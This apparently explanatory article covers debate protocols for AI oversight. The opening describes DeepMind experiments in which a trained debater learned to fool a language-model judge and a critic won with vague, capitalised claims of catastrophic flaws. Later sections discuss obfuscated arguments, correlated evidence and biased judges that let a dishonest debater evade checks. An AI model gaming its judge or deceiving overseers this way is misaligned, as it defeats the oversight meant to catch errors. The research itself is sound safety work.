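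Google DeepMind trained debaters on competition mathematics. Alice proposed a solution, Bob criticised it, and a language model judged whether it was correct. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, so her accuracy peaked early and then fell. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that with Bob, her accuracy rose higher and stayed there. Adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between the peak accuracy with the judge alone and the peak with training on the correct answers.

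Bob also learned to make vague attacks. He sometimes pointed out real mistakes, but he also wrote in capitals and insisted that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs with no length limit on his visible criticism, he fooled the judge this way and accuracy collapsed. The debaters' instructions in the 2026 paper of the same title therefore limit each visible response to 150 words. These attacks worked because the judge was easy to impress, even though a judge could in principle check a solution to a competition problem line by line. A long argument that the judge couldn't check would give Bob even more opportunity to make them.

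In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters in a debate designed to resist obfuscation. The debaters split claims about long reading passages into subclaims, and larger models judged the subclaims that were not split further. The debaters learned little. For the smallest model, the debater who estimated which subclaims were true stayed around 60% accurate, and the other debater's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support.

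Guan and Hou attribute the failure mainly to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what training can teach, though they also list the small models and shallow trees as limitations. They didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. Their plan for future work ends with a test on deep trees with hidden flaws, once the debaters can learn reliably in ordinary debates.

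## Prover-estimator debate: asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

In the debate about whether 8051 is prime, Bob had to pick the range that contained a factor, but he could truthfully say only that each range was about equally likely to contain it. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced *prover-estimator debate* in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. In this version, Alice, the prover, still breaks claims into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely the subclaims are to be true. Alice has to find a mistake in his estimates.

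### The rules

The debaters agree on an aggregator beforehand, and the tree has d levels with q subclaims per claim.

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no. Bob gives a probability that the right answer is yes, and Alice says whether it is too low, too high or about right.
2. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a *joint distribution* over their answers, which is a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of true and false. With two subclaims there are four combinations.
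4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right. This probability is the *marginal*, the total for all combinations in which the subclaim is true. The subclaim becomes the current claim, and the debaters go back to step 2.
5. After d splits, the judge puts the last subclaim to the judgement oracle.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. After each split, let p be the probability Bob gave the current claim earlier, and let m be the probability that the aggregator returns true when the answers are drawn from Bob's new distribution. On average, Alice receives m − p if she said p was too low, p − m if she said it was too high, and nothing if she said it was about right. So she gains when Bob contradicts himself in the direction she predicted. In the last round, the oracle's answer, 1 or 0, replaces m.

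The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. The first split has weight 1/ρᵈ, the last has weight 1/ρ, and the oracle's answer has weight 1. Alice also receives an opening reward of 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability Bob gave her answer.

### How easily a conclusion flips

The factor ρ measures the *stability* of Alice's decomposition. Suppose the answer to each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. The decomposition has stability ρ if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, however the errors are correlated.

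*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the example of a research paper that relies on a statistical assumption. The debaters agree to accept the assumption if most of the published papers in the field support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of the supporting papers, would have to change sides. If each paper had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, this would practically never happen in a large field. But Bob can correlate the errors by giving 96% probability to the true answers and 4% to cases in which a random quarter of the supporting papers are wrong. Each supporting paper is then wrong with probability 1%, and the conclusion is wrong with probability 4%. No other distribution with a 1% error on each paper makes the conclusion wrong more often, so ρ = 4.

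The same calculation works for other votes:

| Aggregator and true answers | Wrong answers needed to flip the conclusion | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, all in favour | 50 of 99 | about 2 |
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favour | 17 of 66 | about 4 |
| Majority of 99, with 50 in favour | 1 of 50 | 50 |
| AND of q subclaims, all true | 1 of q | q |

A proof in which every step has to hold is an AND, so it is as unstable as a bare majority.

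### Why an honest Alice is paid

Suppose the original claim is true, Alice says it is true, and Bob gives it a probability of 20%. The tree has two levels and ρ = 4, so the weights are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Alice says that Bob's probability is too low.

If Bob gives honest probabilities after the first split, m is 100% and p is 20%, and Alice gains 0.8/16 = 0.05. To avoid contradicting himself, he has to give probabilities that make the conclusion wrong with probability 80%. By stability, he must be off by at least 20 percentage points on some subclaim. Alice picks that subclaim, and Bob faces the same choice after the next split.

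| Bob gives honest probabilities | His error by then | Weight | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the first split | 80 points | 1/16 | 0.05 |
| after the second split | 20 points | 1/4 | 0.05 |
| never, and the oracle corrects him | 5 points | 1 | 0.05 |

Bob can divide his error by four each round, but the stakes also quadruple, so waiting doesn't help him. Correcting himself gradually doesn't help either, because the gains from the separate rounds still add up to at least 0.05. Alice also gets an opening payment of 0.2/64, or about 0.003. She earns least when Bob is honest from the start, because she then receives the full opening payment of 1/64 and nothing else.

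In general, an honest Alice earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does and however much computing power he has. This result, the completeness half of the main theorem, requires a decomposition with stability ρ in which Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim, so that she can tell where Bob is furthest off. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems from the UK's AI Security Institute, asks whether a less accurate Alice could also succeed.

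### A hidden flaw followed through two rounds

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims joined by AND. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither debater knows which. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) compares this to a proposed code change that puts all the logic into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but even the person who wrote it may not know where they are.

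Bob knows that the original claim is false, so he opens with 0%. Alice answered yes, so her opening payment is 0.

After the first split, Bob gives 10% to each of the ten combinations in which exactly one subclaim is false. He gives 0% to the combination in which all ten are true, which matches his opening figure, so Alice gains nothing. His probability for each subclaim is therefore 90%.

Alice picks one of them and splits it into ten new subclaims, one of which is false if the chosen one is. Bob gives a 90% probability to all ten being true, and 1% to each of the ten cases in which exactly one is false. This matches the 90% he gave before, so Alice again gains nothing. He now gives each new subclaim a 99% probability of being true.

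She picks one, and the oracle answers:

| What Alice said about the 99% | If the subclaim is true (99% of cases) | If it is false (1% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| too low | +0.01 | −0.99 | 0 |
| too high | −0.01 | +0.99 | 0 |

Alice gains nothing on average because she knows no more than Bob about where the flaw is. Bob never has to find the flaw in this debate, whereas in an ordinary recursive debate he would have reached the false leaf once in a hundred attempts and lost the rest. If Alice had answered no at the start, she would have agreed with Bob, received the full opening reward and been able to say "about right" in every round.

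### Estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth

In this example, Bob's best estimate is obvious. In general, an argument may contain many flaws, in a pattern that neither debater can compute. Bob then needs probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the true answers. The proof that he has them builds his estimates through repeated correction:

1. For every question, start by giving each of the 2^q combinations the same probability.
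2. Look for a test, a small calculation that may call on Alice, whose average result differs by at least δ depending on whether it receives the true answers or answers drawn from Bob's distribution.
3. If there is one, move Bob's probabilities a small step in the direction that narrows the difference, then adjust them so that none is negative and they add up to 1.
4. Repeat until no test finds a difference of δ.

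In the ten-subclaim example, one test counts the true subclaims. The true answers always contain nine, but Bob's starting distribution gives five on average, so the first correction gives more weight to combinations with more true subclaims. Once Bob has spread one flaw evenly over the ten subclaims, a test could only distinguish his distribution from the true answers if it contained some information about where the flaw is.

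The procedure is a form of *online gradient descent*, a standard method for improving a set of numbers step by step, even if an adversary chooses what each step has to correct. A proven bound limits how badly the method can do against any sequence of such choices. If tests kept finding differences of δ for too many steps, they would violate this bound, so the procedure has to stop. The number of steps grows in proportion to 1/δ² when q is fixed.

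The tests include Alice's own choices. If subclaims were true noticeably more often than Bob estimated when Alice said his probability was too low, then "Alice says too low, and the subclaim is true" would be a test that separates Bob's distribution from the truth, and the procedure would not have stopped. Alice can therefore gain only about δ from each such comparison. In the proof, these gains add up over all the rounds, so δ has to be roughly η/(2d) to keep the total below a small number η.

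This gives the soundness half of the theorem. For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that limits her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus η. His strategy is a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²), where n is the length of the question and any gate can call on Alice.

If η is 1% of 1/ρ^(d+1), an Alice who is wrong on a tenth of the questions earns at most 91% of what an honest Alice is sure to earn, so lying lowers her earnings. This half of the theorem doesn't require stability. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, she may earn too little for giving it, but she still gains nothing by lying.

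The correction procedure compares Bob's estimates with the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it in practice. It proves only that a circuit of the stated size exists. AISI notes that the proof depends on an exponential-time algorithm, suspects this is unavoidable, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. In training, Bob would have to learn good estimates from winning and losing debates, and the theorem doesn't guarantee he would.

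### The size of Bob's circuit

The exponential factor arises because Bob's strategy keeps a separate probability for every combination of answers. It grows quickly with the number of subclaims:

| Subclaims per claim (q) | Combinations (2^q) | Factor 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 64 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.07 billion |
| 99 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | about 2.5 × 10⁸⁹ |

The protocol therefore suits deep trees with few subclaims per claim. A vote among 99 papers is too large for it, but a smaller vote can be just as stable. If seven of ten subclaims are true, two of the seven would have to be wrong to cancel the majority, so ρ = 3.5.

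The error allowance η also increases the work, because it has to be much smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1). In a tree with ten subclaims per claim, six levels and ρ = 4, an honest Alice is sure of only 1/16,384. If η is a hundredth of that, 1/η² is about 2.7 × 10¹². Multiplying by the other factors gives about 10²⁴, before counting the length of the question and the constant that the O( ) leaves out. The whole tree has only a million leaves, so Bob would do much better to look at all of them.

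As trees get deeper, the bound eventually falls below the number of leaves only if the trees are stable enough. The bound grows roughly as ρ to the power 2d and the number of leaves is q to the power d, so ρ² must be less than q. For example, with a majority vote over nine subclaims that are all true, ρ is 9/5, so ρ² is 3.24, which is less than the q of 9. A better proof might give Bob a smaller circuit. AISI lists removing one of the factors, or showing that the bound is tight, as an open problem.

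### What went wrong in the first version

In the June 2025 version, Bob gave his probabilities one subclaim at a time. The protocol used each probability to draw a random answer before he gave the next, and he could take the earlier draws into account. If Alice picked a subclaim, the debate continued with Bob's probability for it *conditional* on those draws. But the proof required the marginal probability, which doesn't depend on any draw.

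The difference matters even with two subclaims. Suppose exactly one of them is false, and neither debater knows which:

- The protocol draws an answer for the first subclaim, and it is equally likely to be true or false.
- If the draw says true, Bob has to conclude that the second subclaim is false, and gives it 0%. If the draw says false, he gives the second subclaim 100%.
- Alice picks the second subclaim. She says "too low" in the first case and "too high" in the second.

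The draw is independent of which subclaim is false. The second one is true half the time in either case, so Alice gains 0.5 on average, before weighting, without knowing anything that Bob doesn't. Bob could ignore the draw and say 50% both times, but that would amount to a 25% chance that both subclaims are true, which contradicts what he said about the original claim.

In the corrected version, Bob states the whole joint distribution at once. He can still express that exactly one subclaim is false, but the debate continues with the marginal probability of 50%, so Alice gains nothing. The correction also made the bound on his circuit larger. For ten subclaims, a factor that was 2^(2q), or about a million, in the first version is about a billion in the corrected one.

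### Committing first, and winning only on average

In the soundness half of the theorem, Bob chooses his strategy after Alice has fixed hers. He needs this order because his circuit contains calls to her strategy and is built to withstand tests of a limited size. If Alice could choose a more complicated strategy after seeing his circuit, she might find a new way to tell his estimates from the truth. Bob would then need a larger circuit to answer her, and so on.

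Game theorists call the outcome of such a game a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. One player commits to a strategy first, taking into account that the other will respond as well as possible. Alice must be the one who commits first. If both players' strategies are optimal, the bounds above imply that she answers at most a fraction η·ρ^(d+1) of the questions wrongly, which is 1% with the value of η used earlier.

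*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. It argues that training would be more stable if each debater had one honest strategy that worked against every opponent. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice by some factor, and AISI asks for protocols that work with less.

The guarantee holds only on average over the distribution of questions used in training. Suppose the flaw is equally likely to be in any of ten subclaims, and Alice always says that Bob's 90% estimate for the first one is too high. She gains 0.9 on the tenth of questions where the first subclaim is false, and loses 0.1 on the others. Her average is zero, but on some questions she does very well with a false claim. The debate therefore trains Alice to be right on most questions, but its outcome doesn't tell the judge for certain who is right on a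 particular one. A later protocol gives a guarantee for each question.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras suggest checking Alice's average payoff after training. If it falls below the level the theorem guarantees an honest Alice, she has probably failed to find stable arguments whose subclaims she can answer. A high payoff is good evidence of correct answers only if Bob has learned to respond about as well as the theorem allows, because a dishonest Alice could get the same payoff against a weak Bob.

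### Where stable arguments could come from

Brown-Cohen and Irving report a result from the first version on how to build stable arguments from independent evidence. If enough independent pieces of evidence support each human judgement in an argument, Alice can replace single judgements with majority votes. The construction follows John von Neumann's method for building reliable circuits from unreliable parts.

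The hard part is knowing whether the evidence is independent. A judge might see five studies supporting a claim without realising that they all used the same flawed data set. Asking more questions about each study separately might not reveal this. AISI warns that an AI system could make people overconfident by offering many pieces of evidence from the same source, and that human biases are correlated across judges and over time.

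Most real arguments also have at least one unstable step. In AISI's example, a debater first explains what a question means and then presents several pieces of evidence. If the debater gets the meaning wrong, none of the evidence helps. The theorems assume that such steps are known to everyone, including Bob, which AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

### Barnes's objection

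Beth Barnes, who with Christiano had described obfuscated arguments, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. She was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into subclaims. She also found the paper's title, which mentions avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading.

Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why. He suggested that if a dishonest Alice can no longer benefit from obfuscation, the problem only affects how many true claims Alice can defend, and that many people hadn't known this. Barnes replied that she had always seen the problem this way. She thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, and she didn't think the protocol solved the examples in her original post with Christiano.

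Her reply is consistent with the numbers. In a long proof where every step has to hold, ρ equals q, so an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only 1/q^(d+1), which is less than the chance of picking a particular leaf at random. Barnes made a similar point about the first version's definition of stability, which required the error in a claim to be smaller than the largest error among its subclaims. That excluded every argument in which errors add up. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but Alice's guaranteed reward shrinks as fast as the tree grows.

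Barnes saw two ways debate might still succeed. The first is that obfuscated arguments might rarely matter in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. She thought the debaters in the OpenAI experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also thought counterexamples were easy to find, such as unsupervised translation, where a model learns to translate without seeing translated examples.

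The second is a protocol that can determine whether the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. Such a protocol could accept a long, unstable argument like the proof behind a primality test, where mathematicians would quickly spot a false lemma. Prover-estimator debate doesn't accept such arguments because it tests how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, not how well the debaters understand the subject.

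Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment, and the post had already said that the paper doesn't settle whether most questions have stable arguments. Irving added that stability isn't enough unless Alice can also answer her own subclaims. Without that condition, she could extend a problem to a polynomial, as in arithmetisation, and offer its values at any number of extra points as independent evidence. Any problem would then have a stable argument, even though Alice couldn't compute the values.

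Other readers asked about two assumptions. One wanted to know what happens if Alice can see the flaw and Bob can't. Irving replied that the theorem assumes both debaters have the same basic abilities, as if they were copies of one model, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, for example against claims that sound negative. Alice chooses the subclaims, so she could steer the debate to wherever the bias helps her. Irving called this a big issue because debate is a faster way to evaluate a large tree of human judgements, and a faster evaluation doesn't help if the judgements are biased enough to make the whole tree unsafe.

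Both Barnes and Irving wanted more experiments. Irving thought that studies since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes preferred experiments that use well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each debate, and that test whether the judges reach the right answer with very high reliability rather than whether they beat some baseline by a statistically significant margin. Pfau proposed test questions of the form "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?", where the debaters can see the textbook's proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau thought it was unclear what would count as independent evidence in such a debate.

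## Sampling subclaims by their influence, and the matching lower bound

Prover-estimator debate doesn't require Bob to find the flaw, but its guarantee holds only on average, and a vote among 99 papers is too large for it. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who found and fixed the mistake in the first version of prover-estimator debate, have since designed a simpler protocol with Jonah Brown-Cohen. In their paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Bob draws a subclaim at random instead of giving probabilities for the subclaims, and a calculation sets each one's chance of being drawn.

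### The rules

The debaters again agree on an aggregator for a tree with d levels and q subclaims per claim, and on a limit ρ for how sensitive a conclusion may be to Alice's answers.

1. Alice answers the original question yes or no.
2. She splits the current claim into q subclaims and says which are true and which are false. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the answer she is defending, she loses.
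3. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
4. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, with weights from the same calculation. Alice now has to defend her answer to it, and the debaters go back to step 2.
5. After d splits, the judge puts the last subclaim to the judgement oracle. Alice wins if the oracle agrees with her.

The aggregator must reach the right conclusion whenever all the subclaims are answered correctly, and people must be able to see that it does. If the validity of a split is hard to judge, the aggregator can reject the split, and Alice then loses.

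### Measuring how easily a conclusion flips

A set of subclaims is a *sensitive block* if changing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims would change the conclusion. Suppose she says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and a majority decides. Any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block, because changing those answers leaves only 49 of the 99 papers in favour.

*Fractional block sensitivity* is the largest total weight that one can give to the sensitive blocks without overloading any subclaim. If w(B) is the weight of block B, the task is to

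- maximise the sum of all w(B),
- with every w(B) at least 0, and
- for every subclaim, the weights of the blocks that contain it adding up to at most 1.

This is a *linear program*, a problem of optimising a sum under linear constraints. Every linear program has a *dual*, and *On Block Sensitivity and Fractional Block Sensitivity* (2018) gives the dual of this one. It puts a weight t(i) on each subclaim i instead of on the blocks:

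- minimise the sum of all t(i),
- with every t(i) at least 0, and
- the weights of the subclaims in each sensitive block adding up to at least 1.

The total of any solution to the first program is at most the total of any solution to the second. Multiplying each w(B) by the sum of the t(i) in its block, which is at least 1, does not reduce the first program's total. Regrouping the products by subclaim gives each t(i) a multiplier of at most 1, so the result is at most the sum of all t(i). By a standard theorem, the largest total in the first program equals the smallest total in the second.

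For the vote with 66 papers in favour, both programs give 66/17, or about 3.9:

- Arrange the 66 supporting papers in a circle and give weight 1/17 to every run of 17 neighbours. There are 66 runs, and each paper is in 17 of them, so no paper carries more than 1. The total is 66/17.
- Give weight 1/17 to each supporting paper and 0 to the others. Every sensitive block contains at least 17 supporting papers, so it has a weight of at least 1. The total is again 66/17.

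Bob uses the second set of weights, divided by their total. He therefore draws each supporting paper with probability 1/66 and ignores the papers that Alice says are not in favour. The same method works for other arguments:

| Alice's answers | Smallest sensitive blocks | Weights on subclaims | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of 99, with 66 in favour | any 17 of the 66 | 1/17 for each in favour | 66/17, about 3.9 |
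| Majority of 99, with 50 in favour | any one of the 50 | 1 for each in favour | 50 |
| AND of 99, all true | any one of the 99 | 1 for each | 99 |
| AND of 99, exactly one false | the false one | 1 for the false one | 1 |
| A definition AND a majority of 99, with the definition right and 66 in favour | the definition, or any 17 of the 66 | 1 for the definition, 1/17 for each in favour | 83/17, about 4.9 |

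In the last row, Bob checks the definition with probability 17/83, or about 20%, and each supporting paper with probability 1/83. An indispensable step, such as working out what the question means, therefore adds only 1 to an argument's sensitivity, but an argument with many such steps takes a lot of work to check.

These quantities come from the study of how many places in an input an algorithm must read. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes one program as packing blocks and the other as hitting them. The two answers can differ widely when the programs use whole numbers instead of fractions. For example, only three separate blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers, but a reader must check 50 papers to be certain of the majority. If the majority is false, a reader who checks one paper at random has a 17/66 chance of finding an error.

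Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that fractional block sensitivity is also the smallest ρ for which a split has the stability that prover-estimator debate requires. If we draw a block with probability proportional to its optimal weight and change all its answers, each answer is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ, but the conclusion is always wrong. The two protocols therefore work for the same kind of argument.

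### How a random draw exposes a false claim

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong but passes both checks. Correcting every subclaim she answered wrongly would give the aggregator only right answers, so it would return the right conclusion, which is the opposite of hers. These subclaims therefore form a sensitive block, even if neither debater knows which ones they are.

Bob's weights in this block sum to at least 1, and all his weights sum to at most ρ, so he draws from the block with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice has to defend another wrong answer. The same argument applies at each level, so after d levels, the probability that Alice has lost or is defending a wrong answer to the oracle's question is at least 1/ρᵈ.

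With q = 99, d = 3 and ρ = 4, the tree has 970,299 leaves, and Bob catches a false claim with probability at least 1/64 per debate. A false claim therefore has less than a 1% chance of surviving 293 debates. The judge asks the oracle one question per debate, so it asks 293 questions instead of one for each of the 970,299 leaves. Alice has to answer 297 subclaims in each debate, or about 87,000 in total.

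If ρ = 4, about 18,900 debates are enough for the tree with six levels and ten subclaims per claim. For that same tree, prover-estimator debate allowed Bob a circuit of about 10²⁴ gates. If every split is instead an AND of 99 subclaims, 99% confidence over three levels takes about 4.5 million debates, and it would be less work to ask about every leaf once.

Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but not which of them are true. For votes and ANDs, he can get the weights from a simple formula. A complicated aggregator over 99 subclaims could have nearly 2⁹⁹ sensitive blocks, so its structure has to be simple enough for him to find the weights without listing them all. He can also prove an objection to the judge without being trusted. If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers are in favour, Bob lists each of those 50 papers as a separate block of weight 1, and the judge can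 check that the sensitivity is at least 50.

A limit on sensitivity doesn't prevent obfuscation unless the tree is also shallow. Alice's argument that 8051 has no factor from 2 to 89 was an AND of two ranges at each of seven levels. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, which ρ = 4 allows, but random draws reach the factor with probability 1/128, the same as guessing. For RSA-2048, where the tree would have about a thousand levels, the guarantee would be worthless. But if the debate has only three levels and ρ = 4, Alice can defend an AND of at most 64 leaves, and she can't divide the possible factors of RSA-2048 into 64 ranges small enough for a judge to check.

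Repeating the debate is harmless to an honest Alice only if she knows how the oracle will answer. If she predicts its answer to the last subclaim correctly 99.9% of the time, she still has about a 25% chance of losing at least one of 293 debates. The judge could forgive a few losses, but a false claim might lose only one debate in 64, so an honest Alice must make errors much less often than that.

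### A guarantee for each claim

The guarantee for prover-estimator debate allowed Alice to do well with a lie on some questions if she did badly on others. In the new protocol, the 1/ρᵈ bound applies to each false claim separately, because the probability comes from Bob's draws, which he makes after Alice states her answers. Bob's method also works against every strategy, so Alice no longer has to commit to one first.

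Li and colleagues describe honesty as a *dominant strategy* for both debaters, meaning that it is best whatever the opponent does. This is exactly true for Alice when the true answer has a suitable tree and she can answer all its subclaims, because she then wins every debate. It is only roughly true for Bob, because if he knows which subclaim is false, he does better in a single debate by choosing it than by drawing at random. Over enough repetitions, though, random draws almost certainly catch a false claim. Li and colleagues have not tested on trained models whether this makes training more stable.

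Alice can do better by lying than by being honest when a question's true answer has no tree within the limit. An honest Alice loses every such debate. If she gives the false answer and invents a two-thirds majority at each level to support it, she may win a single debate with probability as high as 63/64. The lie may still have nearly a 1% chance of surviving 293 debates. In training, Alice would therefore need the option of declining to answer, with a better reward than she could expect from lying.

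### Why far fewer questions aren't enough

Li and colleagues also prove that no other way of choosing questions can do much better. To strengthen the result, they combine Bob and the judge into a single checker who sees the whole tree, can talk to Alice and can ask the oracle m questions, choosing each one after hearing the earlier answers.

In the vote with 66 papers in favour, the probabilities that the checker asks about each paper add up to at most m. Averaged over the 66 runs of 17 neighbours in the circle, the probabilities in a run add up to at most 17m/66, so at least one run has a total no larger than that. If we change the oracle's answers for this run, the majority disappears, but the checker can detect the change only if it asks about one of the 17 papers. This happens with probability at most 17m/66, which is m divided by the sensitivity.

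The proof for a deeper tree repeats this step at every level. It assumes that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ under the original answers.

1. For each leaf, write down the probability that the checker asks about it. The total is again at most m.
2. At the top split, choose a sensitive block of subclaims whose branches contain at most 1/ρ of this total. Such a block exists because a block drawn in proportion to the optimal block weights contains each subclaim with probability at most 1/ρ.
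3. Within each chosen branch, do the same at the next split, and continue down to the leaves. The chosen leaves then have a total of at most m/ρᵈ.
4. Change the oracle's answers for the chosen leaves. This flips the chosen subclaims at every level and finally the original claim.

If Alice behaves as she did before the change, the checker can detect the change only by asking about a chosen leaf. Its probability of accepting therefore changes by at most m/ρᵈ, although the claim is true in one case and false in the other. A checker that is wrong with probability at most ε in both cases must ask at least (1 − 2ε)·ρᵈ questions.

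With ρ = 4, d = 3 and ε = 1%, the lower bound is 63 questions, while the protocol uses 293 for the same confidence. The gap grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. Li and colleagues call the protocol *instance optimal* because the bound applies to every tree of this kind, not only the hardest ones.

### Ways around the bound

Each leaf of the tree must be a different question to the oracle. If every leaf of a large AND is the same question, a single answer settles the claim. The tree must also stay fixed when the oracle's answers change. A checker might therefore need fewer questions if Alice could offer a less sensitive argument for the same claim.

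The bound counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it is consistent with the debate with a fully written transcript, where the judge asks the oracle at most one question. In that debate, Bob may consult the oracle freely and has to work through up to qᵈ leaves to find the mistake. The bound shows that if Bob learns about the leaves only by asking the oracle, he and the judge must ask ρᵈ questions between them. It doesn't show that people must answer that many.

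Bob may know more than that, for instance if he understands the subject well enough to spot a false lemma, and Barnes wanted a protocol that uses such knowledge. She also said in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that arguments can trade stability against compactness, and that what matters is how fast exploring the tree yields evidence about which debater is dishonest. For a Bob with no special knowledge, 1/ρᵈ measures that rate.

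A protocol might also exploit Alice's computational limits. The proof has her act as if nothing had changed when the oracle's answers change, and it doesn't account for how much computation this takes. Li and colleagues leave open whether a Bob who can solve the same problems as Alice could exploit her limits.

Finally, the proof changes the answers at arbitrary leaves, as if they were unrelated. Human judgements follow patterns, but nobody knows how to use those patterns the way sum-check uses the structure of a polynomial. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgement, though some weaker knowledge of it might help. The bound doesn't apply to Chen and colleagues' protocol for low-degree oracles, because two such oracles can't differ in just a few answers.

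### Correct arguments that the protocol rejects

If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim and Alice reports this truthfully, she still loses at any reasonable limit. Li and colleagues consider this natural when people judge the evidence, because their judgements are imprecise. Small doubts compound, so an argument that depends on many such judgements being right is weak evidence, even when it is correct.

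This defence is less convincing for mathematics, where every step of a proof may matter and experts can still have good reason to trust the result. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is an extreme case. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report in *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* that more than a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, that estimates of its length reached 10,000 to 15,000 pages, and that nobody has read all of it. If we treat the proof as an AND of 15,000 pages, its sensitivity is 15,000. Bob would need about 69,000 random draws to find a single false page with 99% probability, which is more than four times the work of reading every page once.

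Mathematicians know that the proof contains many errors, but most experts don't see this as a reason to doubt the theorem. Walter Feit wrote in 1983 that experts expected any errors to be small and repairable, and expected none to lead to a new simple group. So the theorem can be true even if a page of the proof is false. But this doesn't make the argument much less sensitive, because Alice would now have to defend the claim that every page is correct or repairable, which is still an AND.

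Daniel Gorenstein, who came closest to managing the project, gave a different reason for confidence. He argued that so many people had worked on simple groups from different directions that they would have come across any important case several times. An argument from repeated evidence like this can have low sensitivity, so Alice might be able to defend the theorem even though she couldn't defend the proof.

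The independence of this evidence is doubtful. The researchers formed a close network, and Habgood-Coote and Tanswell describe reviewers who admitted that they had not followed a paper in detail. John Thompson, one of the leading contributors, reportedly said there was "no chance" that he would find a missing group if he were told that one existed. Gorenstein announced that the proof was complete as of February 1981, but it had a serious gap, which Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed only in 2004 with a monograph of about 1,000 pages. A debate that relied on expert agreement could have ended in 1981 with the theorem accepted and the gap undetected. A long new proof by an AI system wouldn't even have decades of independent work behind it.

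Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for the rest. A program then checks every line of a proof, so its length hardly matters. The debaters would only have to settle whether the formal statement means what people intended, which is one indispensable step and adds only 1 to the sensitivity.

Lean doesn't help with a contract of 1,000 passages whose quality only people can judge. If Alice says the contract is bad, she can name one bad passage, and the sensitivity is 1. If she says it is good, every passage has to be good, and the sensitivity is 1,000. The protocol can therefore confirm that the contract contains a bad passage with far less work than it needs to confirm that it contains none. The debate with a written transcript can do both if Bob can recognise a bad passage, but in this protocol Alice loses before he can use that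 ability. Rejecting such arguments is acceptable if the judge treats the result as "not shown" and has another way to check. It is a serious limitation when the judge needs to know that nothing in a long document is wrong.
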